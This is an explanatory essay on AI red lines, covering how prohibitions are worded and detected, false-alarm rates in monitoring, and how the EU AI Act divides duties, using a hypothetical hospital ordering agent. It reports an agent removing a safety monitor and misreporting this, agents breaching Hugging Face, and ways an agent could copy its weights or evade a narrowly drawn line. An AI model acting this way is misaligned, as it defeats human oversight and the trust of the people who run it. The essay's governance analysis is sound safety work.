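# Human Responsibility for Enforcing AI Red Lines, and How Intervention Protocols Are Specified and Tested

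## What a red line is and what it means to be responsible for one

In AI governance, a red line is a use or behaviour of an AI system that a law, a treaty or an organisation's own rules forbid in advance, whatever its benefits. For example, the European Union's AI Act bans public social scoring, the rating of citizens by their conduct, and the United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. For a red line to have any effect, people have to build systems that stay within it, notice when a system nears it and order a stop, and answer for any crossing.

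### Thresholds, principles and terms of use

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, the campaign that made the term common, applies it only to uses and behaviours too dangerous to allow "under any circumstances". That condition distinguishes a red line from several similar concepts.

A risk threshold is a level of risk, usually some combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, above which an organisation will not proceed without further measures. Developers find it easier to measure what a model can do than to estimate risk, so they mostly work with capability thresholds, which *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) defines as model capabilities, fixed beforehand, at which extra safety measures become necessary. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, has two such levels. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a model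 at the "High" level requires added safeguards, and at "Critical" the company must halt development until its safeguards meet a higher standard. At the 2024 Seoul summit, leading AI companies made similarly conditional commitments, promising to name the thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". A red line in the strict sense has no such exception and applies however good the safeguards are.

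People also use the term more loosely. The Global Call's own organisers cite OpenAI's conditional halt as an early red line. An earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used "red line" for capabilities that would call for stronger safeguards, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a red line is likewise a threshold that triggers a large response from developers or governments. The participating researchers disagreed about whether such lines work. One of them, formerly at a leading laboratory, called a red line "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". The remark fits the strict sense even better, because whoever applies an absolute prohibition does not have to judge whether a case is exceptional, and cannot make an exception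 when it is. With a threshold, somebody still has to decide whether the safeguards are good enough, and that person can be wrong or under pressure.

Ethical principles such as fairness and transparency can be met to different degrees, and they sometimes conflict. Kun (2025) points out in *Can AI be Accountable?* that accountability requires disclosing information about a system, which can conflict with privacy, intellectual property and safety. Someone then has to weigh one principle against another. Drafters write red lines for cases where they want no such weighing. A document can contain both principles and red lines, as does UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, which all 193 member states adopted. It mostly states values and principles, but it also calls for a ban on social scoring and mass surveillance.

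Terms of use are a contract that the company writes, can revise, and usually enforces by closing the customer's account. A contract term can prohibit the same things as a red line, but it binds only the parties to the contract. According to the Global Call for AI Red Lines, in early 2026 Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the US Department of War that ruled out fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the company refused to remove those terms. The restriction held because one company was willing to risk losing the business. Its competitors could have chosen otherwise, which is presumably why more than a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter urging their own firms to keep the same limits.

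### Use lines and behaviour lines

A use line restricts what people may do with AI, even if the system could do the job. It may forbid a government from giving an AI system authority to launch nuclear weapons, or a police force from using AI for mass surveillance. A behaviour line restricts what the system itself may do, whoever is instructing it. Two common proposals are that an AI system must never copy itself without explicit human authorisation, and that it must refuse to help any unauthorised user build a biological weapon.

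The same subject can have both a use line and a behaviour line. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's policy blog, takes surveillance as its example. The use line prohibits deployers from watching public spaces with AI. The behaviour line prohibits an AI agent from tracking the neighbours' movements, even when its owner asks it to keep the street safe. The essay argues that developers should demonstrate before release that a system will stay within its behaviour lines, much as the operator of a nuclear plant must prove a very low probability of failure before starting the reactor. It concedes that the developers of current large language models probably cannot do this.

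Red lines on AI behaviour are hard to separate from red lines on AI use. A machine cannot owe a duty, so even a behaviour line has to be addressed to somebody, and the Global Call words its examples of behaviour lines as bans on developing, deploying or releasing certain systems. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) dropped the distinction for this reason. It classified rules in twenty jurisdictions that host no leading AI developer, and nearly every prohibition would have fallen into the same category, because legislatures regulate the conduct of people and organisations. It instead sorted prohibitions by whether they target what a system can do, what someone uses it for, or what harm results. A ban on a capability calls for testing before release, a ban on a use for policing of conduct, and a ban on an outcome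 for incident reports and liability.

In the study's count, prohibitions in the twenty jurisdictions address what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, "so enforcement waits on harm". The study is a working paper, and it leaves out the United States, China and all defence and national security rules, which would include the lines on nuclear command and autonomous weapons. Even so, the imbalance it finds for civilian AI is large. The distinction between use and behaviour still matters in practice because it affects who must act and when. Deployers and users comply with a use line when they use the system, while developers have to do most of the work of complying with a behaviour line before anyone uses it.

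### The Global Call of September 2025

In March 2024, scientists meeting in Beijing, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, called for red lines to prevent catastrophic risks from AI (*Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, 2024). On 22 September 2025, Maria Ressa, the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations General Assembly in New York. Three nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, organised the campaign. More than 200 prominent people and 50 organisations signed at the launch, and by mid-2026 the campaign had over 300 people and 90 organisations as signatories. They include former heads of state, such as Mary Robinson of Ireland and Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia, and a few senior staff at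 companies that the lines would bind, such as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton.

The signatories asked governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026, and to make them operational, with robust enforcement. They did not say which lines. The campaign offers examples but endorses none, and leaves governments to choose the lines and settle definitions in "scientific-diplomatic dialogues" with experts. People who disagree about particular bans could therefore sign the same text, but signing it commits them to none of those bans. The organisers have since held six workshops in five countries and report that the same six subjects came up each time: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities, lethal autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. Agreeing on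 these subjects does not settle what the lines should be. Five weeks before the deadline, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was asking countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within another year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

### Who is involved: a hospital's ordering agent

In a hypothetical case, a hospital uses an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with some independence, to order medicines. The agent reads the patient's record and the doctor's notes, drafts an order and sends it to the pharmacy. Repeat orders for common drugs go through without a person checking them. A software firm built the agent on a language model that it licenses from another company. The hospital and the firm have agreed on two red lines. Nobody may use the agent to give a patient an experimental drug without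 that patient's consent (a use line), and the agent must never release an opioid order before a pharmacist approves it (a behaviour line).

| Role | In the example | What this party does |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model company | Trains the language model and tells customers where it is unreliable |
| Integrator | The software firm | Connects the model to patient records and the pharmacy, and builds the approval screen |
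| Designer | Mostly the firm's product team | Decides the agent's purpose, permissions and controls |
| Deployer | The hospital | Puts the agent to work on its wards and staffs the pharmacy |
| Overseer | The pharmacist on duty | Approves or rejects opioid orders and can suspend the agent |
| Regulator | The national health-product authority | Sets binding requirements, inspects and can impose penalties |

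A party's role depends on what it does. If the hospital's IT department edits the list of drugs that need approval, the hospital takes on part of the designer's role. Statutes have their own terms for some of these parties. EU law, for example, calls the developer a "provider" once it places a system on the market.

### Four senses of "responsible"

Suppose that one night the agent releases a morphine order at ten times the right dose without a pharmacist's approval. A nurse notices that the patient's breathing has slowed and gives the antidote. The patient recovers after three days in intensive care. Investigators find that the model misread 2 milligrams as 20 in a scanned note. They also find that a software update the week before had dropped one morphine product from the list of drugs that need approval, so the order never appeared on the pharmacist's screen. The firm's release manager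 had read a test report that described this fault and shipped the update anyway to meet a delivery date.

Asking who is responsible can mean asking who caused the outcome. The model company partly caused the overdose, which would not have happened without the misreading. So did the software firm and, arguably, whoever scanned the note badly. Because the overdose had several causes, identifying one settles little. The model company had told its customers that the model makes this kind of error and that a person must check every dose.

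The question may also be about who had a duty beforehand. The pharmacist did, because her job that night was to check opioid orders before they reached the ward. She did not check this one, but it would be unfair to blame her. Blame requires that a person had some control over what happened and knew about it, or at least should have known, and she had neither control nor knowledge. The release manager had both, since he knew about the fault and could have held back the update. If he had never seen the test report, whether he was to blame would depend on whether he should have asked for one.

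The hospital may have to pay compensation even if it did nothing blameworthy. In some legal systems, the patient has a claim against the hospital simply because they were in its care, and the hospital can then try to recover the money from the software firm. So the model company was a cause, the pharmacist had the duty, the release manager deserves the blame and, in those legal systems, the hospital owes the money.

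The crossing of the red line needs its own inquiry because it is a separate event from the injury. The agent crossed the line when it released an opioid order without approval, and it would have done so even if the dose had been correct and nobody had been hurt. If a pharmacist had approved the wrong dose by mistake, the patient would have been harmed without the line being crossed. The model company helped cause the injury but not the crossing, which came entirely from the update.

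### Accountability as a relation

Someone can be responsible in all four senses and still never have to explain their conduct to anyone. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), a study of European Union institutions, defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an inspectorate. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The definition is useful because any of these parts can be missing, and each missing part is a different defect.

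Without the forum, there is only transparency. The hospital could publish a log of every order its agent releases, but if it is nobody's job to read the log, nobody has held the hospital to account. Without the obligation, the software firm can issue whatever statement it likes and withhold the test report. If the forum cannot ask questions, it can only listen. Kun observes that writing on AI accountability often leaves out the questioning stage.

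Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires sanctions. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens thinks the possibility of a sanction, even one the forum never imposes, separates being held to account from merely supplying information, and Kun says there is no accountability without a sanction. For Bovens, the consequences can be informal, as when publicity ruins a career, and another body may impose them. An audit office, for example, usually cannot punish anyone, but it reports to a parliament that can. This matters for AI because Schwab and colleagues found that almost every body set up to evaluate AI in the twenty jurisdictions they studied lacks the power to act on its findings. By Bovens's test, such a body can still be part of an accountability relation, but only if a regulator or court takes up its findings.

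The actor can also be hard to identify. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to what an organisation does that outsiders cannot tell whom to question. A forum can respond by holding the whole organisation to account, by making the person at the top answer for everyone, by picking any member, or by judging each individual on his or her own contribution. Bovens considers the last of these the fairest, and gives the example of a disciplinary tribunal that examines an individual doctor's conduct after a medical error. Pharmacists generally belong to a profession with a disciplinary body, and software release managers generally do not. In the hospital case, the existing forum would therefore question the pharmacist, the one person who could not have done anything, while the man who shipped the update answers only to his employer. The agent can generate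 text about why it released the order, which investigators may find useful, but it cannot serve as the actor, because a sanction has to fall on a person or an organisation to change anyone's conduct.

Bovens reserves the term "accountability" for conduct that has already taken place, though he adds that people who expect to face questions adjust what they do beforehand. That may be enough for most hospital errors, since staff can do better on the next order, but it suits the gravest behaviour lines poorly. The OECD blog essay argues that fines and even criminal penalties cannot deter behaviour that leads to an irreversible loss of human control. It proposes that the developer first show a regulator why the system will not cross the line, and redesign the system if the developer cannot show this. Bovens mentions a similar practice in politics, where parliamentary committees make ministers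 defend their position before they leave for Brussels and can force a change if the defence does not convince.

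## How to write a red line so that a crossing can be recognised

A developer can show a regulator that a system will stay within a red line only if the two agree on what would count as crossing it. The rule "no dangerous autonomy" is too vague for that. Every AI agent acts without step-by-step instructions, so the rule depends entirely on the word "dangerous", and people will argue most about that word after something has gone wrong. If an agent opens an unexpected network connection, neither the engineer who sees it happen nor an inspector who later reads the log can tell whether the rule required stopping it.

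### From a principle to a trigger

A drafter has to name a specific event to make the rule enforceable. "Dangerous autonomy" could refer to several events, and many proposals include a system copying itself without permission. That event still needs a narrower definition, because companies routinely run many instances of the same model, and some agents start helper agents as part of their work. The drafter also has to decide whether a compressed or partial copy counts. The table shows one possible version, in which "weights" are the numbers that a model learns in training and cannot run without.

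| Step | What the drafter has to settle | One answer for unauthorised copying |
|---|---|---|
| Event | What happens, and where | An agent puts its own weights, or a working compressed version, on a machine outside the approved list |
| Evidence | Which records would show it | Logs of file transfers and program starts, and a register of approvals |
| Measurement | How somebody gets from the records to a yes or no | Compare every transfer from the weight store with the list and the register |
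| Warning line | What tends to come first, early enough to act on | The agent looks for passwords to the weight store, or tries to reach an outside machine |
| Red line | What counts as a crossing, whatever the reason | Any such copy without prior approval from a named person |

The evidence of a crossing has to be stored where the agent cannot change it. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor from code and given a false account of doing so. The register of approvals has a different weakness, since it shows that somebody approved a copy but not whether they thought about it. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* records that the same worry about human control of weapons came up when 76 experts met in London in December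 2025.

Narrowing the principle also leaves out some of the behaviour it was meant to prevent. An agent that talks an employee into copying the weights has arguably done what people feared when they objected to dangerous autonomy, yet it has not crossed the line as written. The London participants expected capable systems to find such workarounds. A drafter can broaden the event that the line describes or add another line, but no wording that an inspector can check will cover all of the original concern.

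### Which prohibitions make good lines

In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, members of one of its councils, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, set out three criteria for a red line. The prohibited behaviour should be well defined and measurable (clarity). A violation should cause severe harm and clearly breach social norms (obvious unacceptability). The line should hold across contexts, countries and times (universality). They add that compliance should require more of developers than a simple output filter, because they want red lines to improve safety engineering as well as prohibit behaviour.

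The council members then list nine candidate behaviours and concede that some of them fall short. "No advising on weapons of mass destruction" is unclear because what counts as effective advice depends on the user's intent and prior knowledge. A microbiologist may learn nothing from a paragraph about growing bacteria, while a novice may find the step they were missing. Defamation has grey areas, and its definition varies between jurisdictions. The categories protected by discrimination law also vary widely. The ban on physical attacks contains a possible exception for authorised military use, so it is arguably not universal either.

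The criteria conflict, because the most obviously unacceptable behaviours are not always the easiest to define. Help with weapons of mass destruction is about as obviously unacceptable as anything on the list, but it is one of the hardest to define. Unauthorised copying is easier to define, but many people would not find it outrageous if the copy did nothing.

Drafters keep the red line on weapons but test whether the model is able to help make them, so that nobody has to judge each answer. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the High level for biology and chemistry if it gives people with basic technical training "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. An evaluator can approximate this with an uplift study, which gives one group of novices the model and another only the older tools, then compares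 how far each gets. The London participants suggested uplift studies for manipulation as well.

Requiring red lines to be measurable can leave some risks without one, as OpenAI's treatment of autonomy shows. The company sets thresholds only for capabilities that meet five criteria, one of which is that the company can build evaluations that closely track the potential harm. In the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, it judged that long-range autonomous action and self-replication did not yet qualify, and made them research topics without High or Critical levels. A model's growing ability to replicate itself would therefore prompt more study and perhaps a new threshold, but no halt.

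### Legal prohibitions and capability thresholds

Article 5 of the EU AI Act lists the practices that the Union bans, and a breach can bring the Act's highest fines. The bans apply to conduct, namely selling a system, putting it into service or using it in a forbidden way. One of them covers AI systems that infer people's emotions in the workplace or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. An inspector can mostly tell whether a system breaches this ban by looking at what it does and where it runs. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 limit the ban to emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. Under this reading, a call centre may not track its employees' anger from their voices, but tracking its customers' anger does not breach this particular ban. The guidelines do not bind the courts, which have the final word on what the Act means.

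The same article's ban on subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques is much harder to apply, because an authority must show that the technique materially distorted someone's behaviour, or aimed to, and that significant harm followed or was reasonably likely. The experts in London thought that requiring this sort of proof could defeat a red line on manipulation. Psychological effects differ from person to person and often appear late, and several participants argued that regulators who wait for quantifiable evidence may never act.

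A capability threshold describes what a model can do, so it can be crossed before anyone has misused the model. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is High for cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for instance by automating attacks from start to finish on "reasonably hardened targets". It is Critical if it can build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws unknown to the software's makers) for many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack given only a high-level goal.

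OpenAI has since paraphrased these levels in ways that slightly change their meaning. A company post about cyber resilience described High as including models that "meaningfully assist" with complex intrusions, which a model could do without automating anything. *Path to Astra*, which on 1 September 2026 designated OpenAI's Astra model as the company's first at the Critical level, replaces the framework's "without human intervention" with "without a person guiding each step". A model that needs help twice during a long attack would meet the later wording but arguably not the earlier one. These paraphrases may only be simplifications for general readers, but an outside body enforcing the threshold would have to know which wording governs. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the danger as the risk of enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks. This is an outcome, so an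 evaluator would first have to work out which abilities lead to it.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy relies on similar wording. Its CB-1 threshold concerns models that can significantly help people with basic technical training to produce known chemical or biological weapons. CB-2 concerns significant help to more capable groups in producing novel weapons, with potential for damage far beyond past catastrophes. Somebody has to decide what "significantly" means in each case. Courts eventually decide what the contested words in Article 5 mean and give their reasons in public, whereas the developer that chose the words of a capability threshold also runs the tests, interprets the results and, within its own procedures, can rewrite the threshold. However, a capability threshold makes it possible to act before anyone has suffered harm.

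### Too early or too late: automated AI research

A red line on AI systems that carry out AI research is especially hard to place, because the activity increases by degrees and is already under way. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports the interviews in which one researcher called a red line a dumb but trustworthy supervisor. The team invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five came from elsewhere in industry and from nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

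Although participants were divided over red lines, almost all favoured transparency measures, such as mandatory reporting of progress in automation. Five clearly preferred transparency to fixed thresholds. Even supporters of red lines saw problems in applying them. One forecaster said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger that prompted it. Another participant said that a line drawn too early could hold back beneficial work, and that one drawn too late is "useless when you actually need" it. A researcher at a leading company expected any threshold set now to look "pretty silly" in hindsight, because AI might pass it without much happening.

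The study is better evidence for these arguments than for how many researchers hold them. Only 14% of those invited took part, and ten of the 25 participants came through personal contacts and referrals. The team also used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to sort transcripts by position for its charts.

OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement illustrates the complaint about timing. The framework gives two alternative tests. The first, a leading indicator, is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", a phrase evaluators could argue over for a long time. The second, a lagging indicator, is met when AI causes a full generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024 (four weeks, in OpenAI's example) and the pace holds for several months. At four weeks per generation, the company would have built three or more new generations before the lagging test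 was met.

A red line can include a numerical threshold. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that developers set common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Lower values mean better prediction. The Vanguard USA reports the values he published on a logarithmic scale: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that had begun to solve open mathematical problems. He expects further transformative abilities at about 0.68 to 0.7. Developers would agree not to go below a certain value until they had better ways to understand and monitor AI behaviour.

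There is little room to dispute whether a model has passed a number like this, but the number is decoupled from danger in the way the forecaster described. Pachocki acknowledges that developers use different test data, that the value does not translate directly into tasks, and that letting a model reason step by step makes it more capable without lowering its perplexity. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot verify the published values because they come from OpenAI's internal code. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* pairs perplexity with other evaluations and accepts that interpreting any shared standard "will inevitably require some degree of judgment".

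### Warning lines

If nobody can place the red line exactly, a trigger short of it at least gives people time to act. The London participants proposed capability milestones that would automatically tighten restrictions before people could lose control of a system. They did not define the milestones, and they noted that any limit on self-improvement would be arbitrary. An arbitrary warning line does less damage than an arbitrary red line, because setting it too low leads to an unnecessary review rather than an unnecessary ban.

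A warning line can reverse the burden of proof, so that a developer acts when it can no longer rule out a dangerous capability, without waiting to confirm it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, though it had not confirmed this. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and began monitoring every agentic use of the model, including in training. Acting on uncertainty suits capability tests well, because a low score may only mean that the testers failed to draw out what the model can do.

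*PRISM Risk Signal Framework* (Lee, 2026), a single-author working paper, proposes numerical triggers for warnings about AI models. Lee collected about 397,000 answers from seven models to forced-choice questions about which values, kinds of evidence and sources should prevail. A model shows a "watch signal" if it meets one of two numerical conditions and a "confirmed risk" if it meets both. OpenAI's gpt-5-nano, for example, chose security over competing values 96.6% of the time, above a trigger of 95%. Anyone can rerun such a test and check the result. But Lee set the triggers according to what was unusual among these seven models, and has not yet tested whether unusual answers predict harmful behaviour. The triggers could therefore flag an unusual but harmless model, and would miss a fault that all seven shared.

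How far a warning line should be from the red line depends on how fast the agent can act and how fast people can respond. If an agent needs twenty minutes to get from its first search for passwords to a finished copy of its weights, and the engineer on call needs thirty minutes to respond, a warning at the first search comes too late. The drafter then has to move the warning line earlier or have the system pause until the engineer arrives. An earlier line will catch more innocent behaviour. Agents also look for passwords for ordinary reasons, so the people who answer the alarms have to sort the ordinary cases from the dangerous ones.

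### Rare events and false alarms

Most of those alarms will be false, even if the detector seems very accurate. Suppose people run an agent a million times a day and one run in 100,000 crosses a line, so there are ten crossings a day. A detector that catches 99% of crossings and wrongly flags 1% of other runs would raise about 10 true alarms a day and about 10,000 false ones, because so few runs cross the line. The table shows how this changes with the false-alarm rate, assuming a reviewer spends ten minutes on each alarm.

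| Innocent runs flagged | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real | Reviewing time a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10 | about 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1,670 hours |
| 0.1% | about 10 | about 1,000 | 1 in 100 | about 170 hours |
| 0.01% | about 10 | about 100 | 1 in 11 | about 18 hours |

At the 1% rate, the deployer needs more than 200 reviewers working eight-hour shifts, and each will see a real crossing about once every three weeks. They learn to expect false alarms and are likely to dismiss a real one. If the system halts every run that the detector flags, it interrupts 10,000 legitimate tasks a day, and the deployer will be tempted to switch the detector off. At the 0.01% rate there are about 110 alarms a day, and two or three people can review each one properly.

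Raising the catch rate from 99% to 100% would add only one true alarm every ten days, so for most lines a deployer gains more by cutting false alarms. The exception is a line so grave that one missed crossing is intolerable. An alarm is the wrong tool for such a line, and the system has to make the act impossible. The gravest crossings will probably also be the rarest, which means more false alarms for each real one. If one run in ten million crosses the line, even the detector with the 0.01% false-alarm rate raises about 1,000 false alarms for each real one.

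Putting a second detector behind the first can help a great deal if the two make different mistakes, but they may fail together if both depend on reading the model's written reasoning. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes down its intention to cheat, which is easier to catch than one that leaves it out. Monitoring everything also takes a lot of compute. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, the company expanded its monitoring, which added about 20% in compute overhead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

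### When exact detection is possible

Whether engineers could ever eliminate both missed crossings and false alarms depends on how the red line is worded. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, a preprint dated 5 November, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) treat a policy as a set of forbidden outputs and a guard as a program that reads each output and blocks or passes it. An exact guard blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. They prove that if a language model can produce any finite string of text, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can determine in finite time whether any given string is forbidden.

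An algorithm that decides the policy can serve as the guard, which proves one direction. For the other, suppose somebody has an exact guard and wants to know whether a certain string is forbidden. They can try prompts and random seeds one after another until the model produces that string, which must happen eventually because every string is possible, and then run the guard on it to get the answer. An exact guard therefore always yields an algorithm that decides the policy, so an undecidable policy has no exact guard. Every guard for such a policy must err on infinitely many strings, because a list of corrections would make a guard with finitely many errors exact. A guard that blocks everything forbidden therefore also blocks infinitely many permitted outputs.

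An algorithm can always check whether a text contains a phrase from a banned list, but no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it would do something harmful when run. If you add a harmful action after the last step of a harmless program, the new program does harm exactly when the original one finishes. An algorithm that could always detect harm could therefore also tell whether any program finishes, which Alan Turing proved in the 1930s is impossible.

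The theorem proves less about real systems than its title might suggest. A deployed model stops at some maximum length, so it has finitely many possible outputs and an exact guard exists in principle, though no general method can build one from the length limit alone. The theorem also counts strings without considering how often they occur. Amer and colleagues show that, for any fixed pattern of use, some guard can block every forbidden output while wrongly blocking permitted ones as rarely as one likes. They give no such guarantee against an adversary who searches for outputs that a fallible guard will pass. They also acknowledge that several of their results are close to older ones.

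A monitor that sees every action a program takes, and can stop each one, can exactly enforce a ban on a specified list of actions. OpenAI's decision to train frontier models with no live internet access is a ban of this kind, because any connection to the live internet is a crossing and nobody has to interpret it. Exact enforcement is not possible when the harm lies in the content of an otherwise ordinary action, such as sending a file. A ban on copying to unapproved machines is therefore a far better candidate for exact enforcement than a ban on weapons advice.

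Even exact enforcement depends on people having chosen the right rule. In the hospital example, software could have perfectly enforced the rule "no listed opioid leaves without approval", and the morphine order would still have gone through because that product was no longer on the list.

For red lines that depend on meaning or effect, Amer and colleagues recommend writing down which errors the policy tolerates, at what rate, under what use and against which adversary, and who reviews the mistakes. Tolerating some errors is compatible with an absolute prohibition if the error rate applies to the detector and the prohibition to the conduct. Answers that help with weapons are always forbidden, for example, but the developer states how many of them its filter may miss and has to defend that number.

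Choosing the number also determines how much legitimate material is blocked. A stricter filter is not automatically safer, because it may withhold a warning or a remedy that somebody needs. Amer and colleagues add that a human approval step counts as oversight only if the reviewer has the information, time and authority to question the outcome. A reviewer who opens a thousand false alarms for every real one does not have time to question each outcome.

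## How duties are divided among designers, developers and deployers

A reviewer with too many false alarms to check cannot rebuild the detector or hire more reviewers, because those decisions belong to the firm that designed the system and the organisation that runs it. Most AI products involve several parties, and a red line is likely to fail if each assumes that another is responsible for it. Legislators have begun to divide these duties by statute, and companies also divide them by contract.

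### Four principles for dividing duties

Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, derives four principles from the Act and from writing on risk regulation. Under the principle of control, whoever controls part of a system must prevent the harm that part could do. Foreseeability gives the duty to whoever can reasonably anticipate the harm, benefit to whoever profits from the system, and capability to whoever has the expertise, resources and access to address the problem. The table applies these principles to the hospital's ordering agent.

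| Principle | Who would have the duty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The software firm for the opioid line, the hospital for the line on experimental drugs | The firm writes the approval list and ships updates, but only hospital staff can ask a patient for consent |
| Foreseeability | The model company for misread notes, the firm for the faulty update, the hospital for tired staff at night | Each knows things about the system that the others do not |
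| Benefit | All three | The model company and the firm earn fees, and the hospital saves pharmacists' time |
| Capability | The model company for reading errors, the hospital for clinical checks | Only the model company can retrain the model, and only the hospital can test the agent on its own patients' records |

Under all the principles, the firm is responsible for the update that dropped a morphine product from the list. It controlled the list, its own test report described the fault, it earned money from the product, and it could have held back the release.

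Responsibility for the misread dose is unclear. The model company foresaw this kind of error and is best able to reduce it, but it cannot control whether an order goes out unchecked. The hospital can decide which orders a person must read, but it cannot retrain the model. For unclear cases, Teichmann suggests asking who controls the relevant aspect of the system and can fix it. Here the question has two answers, because reading the dose and checking the order are separate tasks. The model company should improve the reading, and the firm and the hospital should make sure somebody checks. This works only if the model company tells the others about the errors it knows of.

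The party that benefits most from an agent may not have the most control over it. If the hospital needs fewer pharmacists at night, it may gain more from the agent than anyone else, yet nobody there could have seen that a product was missing from the list. Benefit is a better guide to who should pay for precautions than to who should carry them out. In Teichmann's example, a bank that saves money by automating credit scoring should spend some of the savings on compliance.

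The party that can foresee a problem may also be unable to fix it. A pharmacist may notice that colleagues at the end of a long shift approve orders without reading them, but only the firm can redesign the approval screen. The pharmacist's knowledge helps only if the hospital has a duty to pass it on and the firm has a duty to act on it.

A more general weakness of the control principle is that a company can reduce its duties by giving up control. If the firm let every hospital edit the approval list freely, it could argue that it was no longer responsible for the list. But it would still have chosen to hand over control, and it could have foreseen what some hospitals would do.

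### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

The AI Act has no separate category for designers. It mainly distinguishes between providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system professionally. In the hospital example, the software firm is the agent's provider and the hospital is its deployer. The heaviest duties apply only to high-risk systems, which include AI in certain products that need an outside safety assessment, as many medical devices do, and AI for listed purposes such as hiring and credit scoring. The example assumes that the agent is high-risk.

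Article 16 gives most of the duties to the provider, and much of the work comes before the first sale. The firm has to manage risks, test the agent for accuracy and robustness, write documentation and instructions, build in automatic logging, and design the agent so that people can oversee it. It also needs a quality-management system with a procedure for handling changes, and it must complete a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements. If the firm later learns that the agent does not comply, it has to correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. The release manager who shipped an update despite a test report describing the fault would probably have put the firm in breach even if no patient had been harmed.

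Under Article 26, the hospital must follow the firm's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must make sure the data it feeds in is suitable, a duty that would cover badly scanned notes. It must also monitor the agent and keep its logs for at least six months. If the hospital has reason to think the agent presents a risk, it must suspend use and tell the firm and the authorities. This duty would apply after the morphine overdose even though the firm's update caused the fault.

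A deployer can become a provider without meaning to. Under Article 25, it takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. A hospital that edits the approval list remains a deployer if the firm designed the list for customers to edit and assessed the agent on that basis. If the hospital's IT department removes the approval step to speed up orders, the hospital has probably made a substantial modification, because the firm's assessment did not anticipate the change and the agent may no longer comply. A hospital that uses a general office chatbot to decide which emergency patients doctors see first also becomes a provider, because the Act lists emergency triage as high-risk.

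The original provider is then no longer the provider of that system, but it must still cooperate and share the necessary information unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use can therefore leave the hospital with all of a provider's duties but little of the provider's knowledge of the system.

### Duties of the companies that build the models

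Whatever its customers build, the model company must meet the requirements of Article 53 of the Act. It must document how it trained and tested the model, give firms that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. These duties help other parties keep to a red line, but they do not restrict what the model does.

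Article 55 comes closer to enforcing a behaviour line. It applies to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) belongs to this category. Providers must evaluate these models, including by attacking them as an adversary would, and mitigate the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

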